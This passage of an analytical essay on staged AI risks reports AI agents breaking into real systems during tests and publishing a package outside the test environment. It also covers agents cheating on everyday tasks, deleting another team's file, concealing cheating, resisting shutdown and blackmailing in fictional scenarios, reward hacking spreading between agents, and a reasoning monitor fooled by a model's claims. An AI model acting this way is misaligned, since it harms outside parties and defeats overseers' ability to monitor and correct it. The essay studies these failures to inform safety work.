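The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. When they added stronger signs at one point that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the live internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of those replays.

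This is recklessness in a fairly ordinary sense. Someone who points a gun at a friend and pulls the trigger is reckless even if he is fairly sure it isn't loaded. Better evidence barely changed what the model did, and that matters more than whether it "really" believed it was in a simulation.

Clear instructions worked better, but their effect faded within a few steps. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since then. A person watching the run could probably have stopped it, but might have had to repeat the order.

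In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software set up around the model). But in September it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of what it believed. It found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. Because Anthropic is judging its own product, the investigation it has arranged with the independent evaluator METR should carry more weight.

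A separate UK government test in August makes the finding about concealment less reassuring. Agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online and showed signs of deception, according to Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The UK testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so a configuration mistake can't explain that case.

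Other developers had similar trouble. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported in August that an error by Meta's testing partner had given a Meta model internet access. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). These cases suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company's training, but neither Meta nor Google has published anything like Anthropic's replays, so it is hard to say how reckless their models were.

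The models in all these tests had instructions to hack something. Their behaviour was dangerous, but it mostly served that task and was not rebellion. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered another outside system because that system held information about the test.

This case wasn't a lasting loss of control either. Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to the Python Package Index, a public software library, which removed it within about an hour, and the run ended when it reached its time limit. None of the Claude models in the three cases disclosed in July tried to copy itself elsewhere.

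### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Hacking exercises may be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary work, where nobody asks them to attack anything. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete everyday tasks and lists such cheating under loss of control. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

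OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are rough. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is too large for a margin of that size to explain. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

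Deleting another team's file is reckless in much the same way as the hacking was, though the stakes are far lower. The results also suggest that recklessness doesn't simply grow with capability. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Newer models also did better in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

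Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that ran 10,000 agent tasks a day would see 80 cases of cheating daily, although Gray Swan's scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than most real work does. Rates also depend a lot on the test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

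Deleting a file does not put an AI beyond human control, but the worry is that small-scale cheating leads to something worse. Faisal describes some evidence for this in research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Noticing and correcting

The third premise is that people won't notice or correct a failure in time, and the 2026 incidents give it some support. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions on their own.

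Testing before release didn't help much either. Anthropic writes that its checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. Amodei raises a more awkward problem: models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did during some of its safety checks. When researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it would treat the situation as real, it behaved worse.

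Monitoring looks more promising. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions as it works, reliably catch this sort of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning and the monitor accepted this.

When many agents work together, catching a failure may not be enough to correct it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents could see their teammates' earlier work, including any cheating. After seeing a cheat that had counted as a success, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

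The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with no examples to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents were cheating on set tasks, so more dangerous behaviour may not spread as easily. Still, the result matters for any plan to correct a group of agents by rejecting bad work.

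### Growing beyond recovery

The fourth premise has the least evidence. One common objection is that an AI has no body and depends on hardware that people own. Amodei answers that it could take over existing robots, and that it might not need a body because people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. These points make a takeover conceivable, but they aren't evidence that it is likely.

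Others expect many AI systems to keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei thinks this is less reliable for AI because developers use similar training methods, so their models may fail in similar ways at the same time. A few bad systems could also do great damage if attack is easier than defence. The test incidents spanned four companies, which fits his worry about shared failures, though models from different companies failed separately and didn't work together.

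Recovery was fairly easy in 2026, partly because the Claude models didn't try to prevent it. Mythos 5 usually stopped when given a clear, recent order, and the research model stopped without one. Models in the blackmail experiments resisted shutdown, but they had access only to a fictional company. Nobody has publicly reported a model that both resisted shutdown and had enough real access to succeed.

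## Have the tiers arrived in order?

By the end of 2026, people could point to harms from the first two tiers and to early warnings of the third. Whether that matches the order Amodei expected depends on what "in order" means.

### Three readings of the order

The staged account could be making any of these claims:

- **Replacement:** each tier ends before the next begins.
- **Overlap:** each tier begins after the one before it, and all of them continue.
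- **Peaks:** all the tiers are present from early on, but they are at their worst at different times.

The claim that later risks replace earlier ones is plainly false. Political campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in 2026 than in 2024, even though AI had begun to run cyberattacks in the meantime. Amodei didn't claim in his Senate testimony that earlier risks would be replaced. He proposed tests covering biological misuse, bias, misinformation and the capacity to escape control, and testing for all of these together would make little sense if he expected bias to be over before control became a problem.

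His wording best fits the overlap reading. He gave the short-term tier no end date, wrote that people would face the medium-term risks in two to three years, and expected trouble with control to grow "as AI systems gain more and more autonomy". His view that the models of 2023 already showed "the first, nascent signs of risk" in biology also slightly supports the peaks reading. But he didn't predict when any tier would be at its worst, and a peak is hard to recognise until well after it has passed.

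### The first clear evidence for each tier

On the overlap reading, we can check the order by looking for the first clear event in each tier outside a laboratory:

**May 2016:** biased risk scores → **November 2025:** AI-run espionage → **January 2026:** a model under test breaks into outside systems

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software for predicting reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants, though the company behind it disputed the analysis. The 2025 event is Anthropic's disclosure of the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. The 2026 event, the earliest of Anthropic's four test incidents, is only a precursor of the long-term tier because nobody lost the ability to stop the model.

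The tiers arrived in order, but this is only a modest success for the forecast. The short-term tier was almost certain to come first, because Amodei defined it as the harms that existed in 2023 or were about to. His only real forecast about the order was that large-scale misuse would come before trouble with autonomous systems. Misuse did come first, by about two months, or eight if the test incidents are dated from when the public learned of them.

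If laboratory results count too, there is no gap between the medium-term and long-term tiers, because the first strong warnings for both came on the same day. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. It also reported that the model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario.

The tiers probably arrived close together because they depend on the same skill. The espionage campaign was misuse, but Claude did most of the work itself, and Amodei had linked that kind of autonomy to the last tier. A model with the skill to carry out such a campaign can also break into a network by mistake.

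### The order Amodei gave in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave a new sequence in which cyber risks had arrived, biological risks "may soon follow", and serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

Cyberattacks had moved ahead of biology, which was Amodei's main worry in 2023. Bias and misinformation had dropped out of the sequence, which now began with the old middle tier. The last tier, which had no date in the 2023 testimony, now seemed only months or a few years away. Amodei thought that if AI kept improving with more computing power for another year or two, it would probably become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

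The new order is harder to test than the old one because "soon" and "not far behind" have no deadline. It is also less sequential. Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test large models for four dangers at once: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He could have proposed phasing in the tests if he had been confident that the dangers would arrive one at a time.

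### Has "long-term" become misleading?

Some forecasters now expect the technology behind the last tier's risks very soon. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

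If they are right, the "long-term" tier is closer now than the "medium-term" tier was in 2023, when Amodei placed the medium-term tier two to three years away. A minister who took "long-term" to mean the 2040s would be badly wrong. But a superhuman researcher isn't the same as a loss of control, and their forecast depends on how quickly AI ability is growing. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced in March 2025.

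METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task, usually in software, and records how long the successful attempts take.
2. An AI agent tries the same task six times.
3. METR repeats this for many tasks and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

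A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

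In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025 it had been about an hour. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the horizon has to grow 74-fold from 27 hours to reach a year of work. That takes about 6.2 doublings (log₂ 74), or roughly 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, so models would reach year-long tasks in about September 2028. The table shows how much this date depends on the starting point and the rate.

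| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November figures | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 22 | September 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer | 62 hours | 3.6 months | 18 | May 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 12 hours | 3.6 months | 27 | February 2029 |
| The slower trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 27 hours | 7 months | 43 | June 2030 |
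| Starting from OpenAI's internal research tasks | about 3 hours | 3.6 months | 34 | September 2029 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, in which the forum analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's older data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by that factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Being wrong about the hours would shift the date by only four or five months, whereas a return to the older growth rate would delay it by almost two years.

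### Why the trend might not hold

Much of the recent speed comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct results. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small budget tenfold in a year, but not once that budget is most of what it has. Growth hadn't slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is the same tenfold growth a year that the post described.

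Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the acceleration it could measure was mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other areas might not have accelerated as much. METR's new tests suggest a similar pattern. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved at this task from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

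Equal multiples of task length also needn't be equally hard steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, because horizons had already passed 30 minutes by then. Nobody has tested how difficulty changes with task length between 27 hours and 2,000 hours.

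Real work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers what agents do for its own researchers. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about 3 hours, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. The agents were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

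Naam (2026) puts more emphasis on this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. His ratios imply that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. He estimates that METR's trend would give the same models horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Critics point out that if more than a fifth of the tasks employees hand over are impossible, no model can reach 80%. That would explain some of the shortfall, but it wouldn't affect a test such as the one by Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Six models tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

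The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI helps the company build better AI. As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though any multiple from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. If faster research produces better models that speed up research again, even 22 months could be too long. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

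All of this concerns ability, and a task isn't dangerous just because it is long. Rewriting a bank's old software could take a programmer a year and harm nobody, while blackmail takes one email. Longer horizons do matter for control, because a model that works for weeks without supervision has more chances to go wrong unnoticed, and any serious attempt to escape would presumably be a long task. But the horizon doesn't measure whether a model would try to escape. In Gray Swan's tests of everyday cheating, one of the most capable models available cheated least.

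"Long-term" is now a poor label for the risks at the start of the last tier, because their precursors have already appeared. The tier ends with human extinction, and the evidence doesn't support either a near or a distant date for that. It would therefore be more honest to drop the label than to replace it with "imminent".

### Slow adoption

The most developed case against short timelines is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who studied election deepfakes. They expect the economic and social effects of AI to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it and changing how organisations work as separate steps, the last of which takes a long time. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs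 around them, which took decades.

On this view, a 2,000-hour time horizon in 2028 would be an invention, and most of its effects would still be far off. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan says of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". He advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy.

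In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that people are adopting AI unusually fast. They say that anyone can open a chatbot today, but a hospital or a law firm still needs time to make it part of important work. They also find it hard to meet their opponents halfway. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, is based on a different view of what causes technology to change society, so averaging the two sets of dates wouldn't produce a sensible compromise. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor's reaction to METR's November results was consistent with his earlier views. He welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

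Good evidence shows that ordinary businesses adopt AI slowly. Even Amodei's prediction about AI-written code came true at Anthropic long before it did at most other companies. But slow business adoption is a less convincing reason to expect a long wait for the later tiers. Criminals can use a model without getting procurement approval or reorganizing an office, and an attack needs only one group to adopt the technology. The test incidents of 2026 depended even less on the technology spreading, since they began on the developers' own computers.

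The main effect of slow diffusion may be to prolong the short-term tier. If hospitals, courts and employers take decades to adopt AI, each new group of adopters can repeat the mistakes of the last, and biased or unreliable systems will still be reaching new places long after misuse has become serious, which fits the overlap reading.

### Other staged accounts

Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar sequence in his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024. He began with harms that had already arrived: divisive echo chambers, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and phishing by criminals. In the near future, he said, people might use AI to create terrible viruses and to build weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He said a threat to human existence would come later, from digital beings more intelligent than people.

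Hinton's tiers cover much the same risks as Amodei's but divide them differently. He counted engineered viruses among the "short-term risks", so he had two periods where Amodei had three. He also drew a different conclusion about what to do. He asked governments to deal urgently with the short-term risks and, in the same speech, called for urgent research directly on the long-term danger, to learn how to stop the new beings from wanting to take control.

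The World Economic Forum stages risks by surveying experts and leaders. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, it asked more than 1,300 of them how severe various risks would be over the next two and ten years.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |

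These rankings closely resemble the staged account, with misinformation first and the broader dangers of AI later. But the survey measures opinion about severity, which makes it closer to the peaks reading. Misinformation barely falls, so the respondents didn't expect it to go away. AI could also climb the ranking partly because other worries, such as a trade war, seem less pressing ten years out. The categories also differ from Amodei's, and a cyberattack by an AI agent could go under two of the three headings in the table.

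The jump from 30th to 5th is also harder to defend now. The respondents answered before Mythos Preview, the test incidents and most other events of 2026, and a two-year outlook from January 2026 has more than a year left.

### Capability thresholds instead of dates

Capability thresholds let developers and lawmakers plan for the later tiers without knowing when they will come. A capability threshold is a tested level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted this approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after Amodei's testimony. The policy's numbered AI Safety Levels are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

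Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous ability that were still no more useful than a search engine. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous ability. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined at first. Because either condition was enough for level 3, the policy put the beginnings of Amodei's second and third tiers on the same level and didn't depend on misuse coming first.

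In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They included tighter security against theft of the model and stronger filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to show that earlier models were below the threshold for these safeguards. It could no longer show this for Opus 4, so it applied them without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

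Thresholds tie safeguards to an ability rather than a date, so they still work when the forecast date is wrong. If the ability appears in 2025 instead of 2027, the safeguards take effect in 2025, and if it never appears, nobody has to put them in place. A developer can also monitor several dangers at once without predicting which will come first.

It is harder to agree on when a model has crossed the line. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic will have met it when two things are true:

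1. Overall progress in AI capabilities is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the public version, thinks it already has. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with a range that extends well above and below it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly due to". Anthropic, which has to apply the safeguards, also decides how to read that phrase and has redacted much of the evidence.

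A capability threshold also measures a model's abilities, but much of the trouble in 2026 came from how models behaved. Mythos 5 could have stopped when it detected signs that its target was real, but it continued. Other harms can't be attributed to a single model. Testing Maven's abilities, for example, would not have revealed that the military had cut most of its civilian harm team.

Amodei admits a related problem with Anthropic's policy. If a developer sets a list of safety requirements in advance, he writes, it may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, and still leave out some of the biggest risks. A company can then revise a voluntary policy, but a legislature would find it much harder to revise a law.

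## Whether present harms build towards catastrophe

In Amodei's account, the harms of one tier don't contribute to those of the next. Several researchers think this is a mistake, because the harms AI does now may be weakening the institutions people would need to survive a catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and has one identifiable cause. Her example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine gets rid of humanity because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

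Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The trigger can be fairly modest if society is fragile enough. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

The two hypotheses also differ in how harm spreads. A superintelligence would affect every area at once, and each resource it acquired would help it acquire the next. Ordinary AI systems disrupt particular areas, such as labour markets or elections, and damage in one area worsens damage in another. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens more closely, meet resistance, and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further.

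### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows what the accumulative hypothesis requires. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100 points. Harms from AI remove 8 points a year, and repairs such as new laws and better security restore 5. A shock such as a very long blackout is fatal if resilience is below 70 when it hits, and survivable otherwise.

Resilience falls by 3 points a year, so it is 70 after ten years and 67 after eleven. Society would survive the blackout in any of the first ten years, but from year 11 the same blackout would cause it to collapse. No single year's decline looks alarming, and anyone who investigated the collapse afterwards would probably blame the blackout.

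| Points regained each year | First year in which the shock is fatal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 16 |
| 7 | 31 |
| 8 | Never |

AI does the same harm in every row. If society recovers as much as it loses, the harm doesn't accumulate, however badly individual people suffer. So a long list of present harms can't establish the hypothesis unless we also know how quickly society recovers. *Resilience* (2026), a paper on how systems break down and recover, similarly notes that if recovery is slow enough, the next shock can arrive before the system has recovered.

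### From deepfakes to war

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after its ingredients of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Propaganda that AI tailors to each person has polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible.
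2. Criminals break into smart household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs.
3. Democracies and dictatorships alike use AI to watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
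5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
6. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The first four steps are the accumulation, and the fifth, a simultaneous attack on three continents, is the trigger. This attack is too large to count as a modest trigger. It is the kind of misuse in Amodei's medium-term tier, and it might be catastrophic even for a healthy society. The scenario supports the accumulative hypothesis only if people would have recovered from the same attack without the first four steps. That is plausible, since rebuilding takes trust and cooperation, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much difference the earlier harms make.

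Kasirzadeh argues that the hypothesis can reconcile people who worry about present harms with people who worry about extinction. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his fears were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that concern Gebru could be early steps towards an outcome as bad as the one Hinton fears, and researchers who study the two separately may miss the connection. She wants central control over the most advanced AI, much as governments try to control nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that track harms in their own sectors and share what they find.

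This only partly reconciles the two camps. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring tool is unfair to the applicant it rejects even if society is no more fragile afterwards, and someone who works on bias for that reason doesn't need the hypothesis to be true. The hypothesis matters more for the staged account. Amodei valued work on nearer risks mainly as practice for the later ones, but if some early harms contribute to later ones, reducing them would lower the later danger directly.

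### Present AI as a risk factor

A more modest claim is that current and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor, which doesn't require society as a whole to become fragile. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) take this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor may not threaten humanity by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

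Before ChatGPT was released, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced several routes from the AI of that time to existential risks that other researchers had already identified. They deliberately did not assume human-level AI.

| Effect of AI | What it could lead to | Risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states over AI | Developers cut corners on safety | Advanced AI with harmful aims |
| The same rivalry, if it turns into war | Countries develop or use weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear war and engineered pandemics |
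| Misinformation on social media | People reject vaccines or can't agree on what to do | Pandemics and climate change |
| AI surveillance | Governments gain lasting power over their citizens | A stable repressive regime |
| Growing power of technology companies | Lobbying distorts political decisions | Any risk that needs a political response |

A risk factor multiplies a risk that already exists, so its importance depends on the size of that risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear war in some decade is 2% and rivalry over AI raises it by a quarter, adding 0.5 percentage points. If the chance of a permanent global dictatorship is 0.1%, AI surveillance could double it and add only 0.1 percentage points.

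Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no such figures. They think rivalry between states probably matters most, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, and surveillance less, because it affects only one. This ranking comes from counting arrows on a diagram, which is a crude way to compare dangers, and they call any conclusions from it "speculative at best". They also say little about how AI might reduce the same risks, for example by helping people plan and coordinate a response, so the net effect could go either way.

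The advantage of this approach is that readers can judge each route separately. They could accept the one through an arms race and reject the one through social media. The Covid-19 pandemic gives some support to the social media route, since anti-vaccine conspiracy theories circulated widely on platforms that use AI to decide what people see. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much that changed the course of the pandemic.

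### Losing influence without a takeover

The routes to catastrophe described so far require things to go visibly wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route on which life could seem to be going well almost to the end.

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why large institutions serve people. The first is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think we easily overlook the second reason because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

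In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP is paid to labour. Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all work, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. Most income will no longer go to workers, and the economy will respond less to what people want. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so early wage growth could be misleading.

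Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. Once AI systems can produce ideas and pass them on, a harmful idea could spread without human believers. A small and mostly harmless example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

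Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and had automated security forces would have even less reason to respond to its citizens.

We can't assume that each of these systems would correct the others. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, this could prevent poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

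The result is a loss of human agency without a takeover. It resembles the case of the hospital that could switch off its software at any time but couldn't function without it. People might still vote and own property while their choices mattered less and less. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

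The takeover argument assumes an AI with badly wrong aims, but this one assumes only competition. The outcome could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so better methods of making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control, which is that much of the work would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

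The argument assumes that AI will outdo people in almost every role, which has not happened yet, so it gives little support to the claim that today's harms are already building towards catastrophe. Reliance on AI would build up instead, and most people would count each step as a benefit. Rising capability drives this change, as it does in the staged account. But here one slow process could run from ordinary office software to the end of human influence, with no separate last tier.

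### Harm that no single answer contains

Harm could also accumulate one person at a time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a tester who read any one of them would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

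Li and colleagues call their main claim the trajectory neglect thesis. It holds that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see:

- **Salience:** there may be no striking event to attract attention, and a gradual change in someone's confidence leaves no record that an investigator can copy and inspect.
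- **Attribution:** if a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may have caused it, or the user may have turned to the assistant because of it.
- **Measurement:** researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide the people who suffer. One study of adolescents found that social media use went with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little or no difference for the rest.

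The cited evidence on chatbots is mixed. In one study, three weeks of conversations with an overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. In a four-week experiment, the kinds of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned did not significantly affect the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

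Li and colleagues claim only that a harm can be serious without being easy to see, not that these harms are as severe as extinction. Nobody has demonstrated the several further steps that would lead from millions of overconfident or lonely users to the collapse of a society.

One possible step towards catastrophe is that people who rely on AI lose the ability to cope when circumstances change. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this. In the model, when AI replaces a person's own exploration, the person can finish today's task sooner, but their capacity to adapt grows more slowly. Above a critical level of AI use, that capacity collapses. If AI instead prompts people to explore more, their capacity to adapt grows faster. We can't determine from the model which is happening to real users.

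### Do societies adapt?

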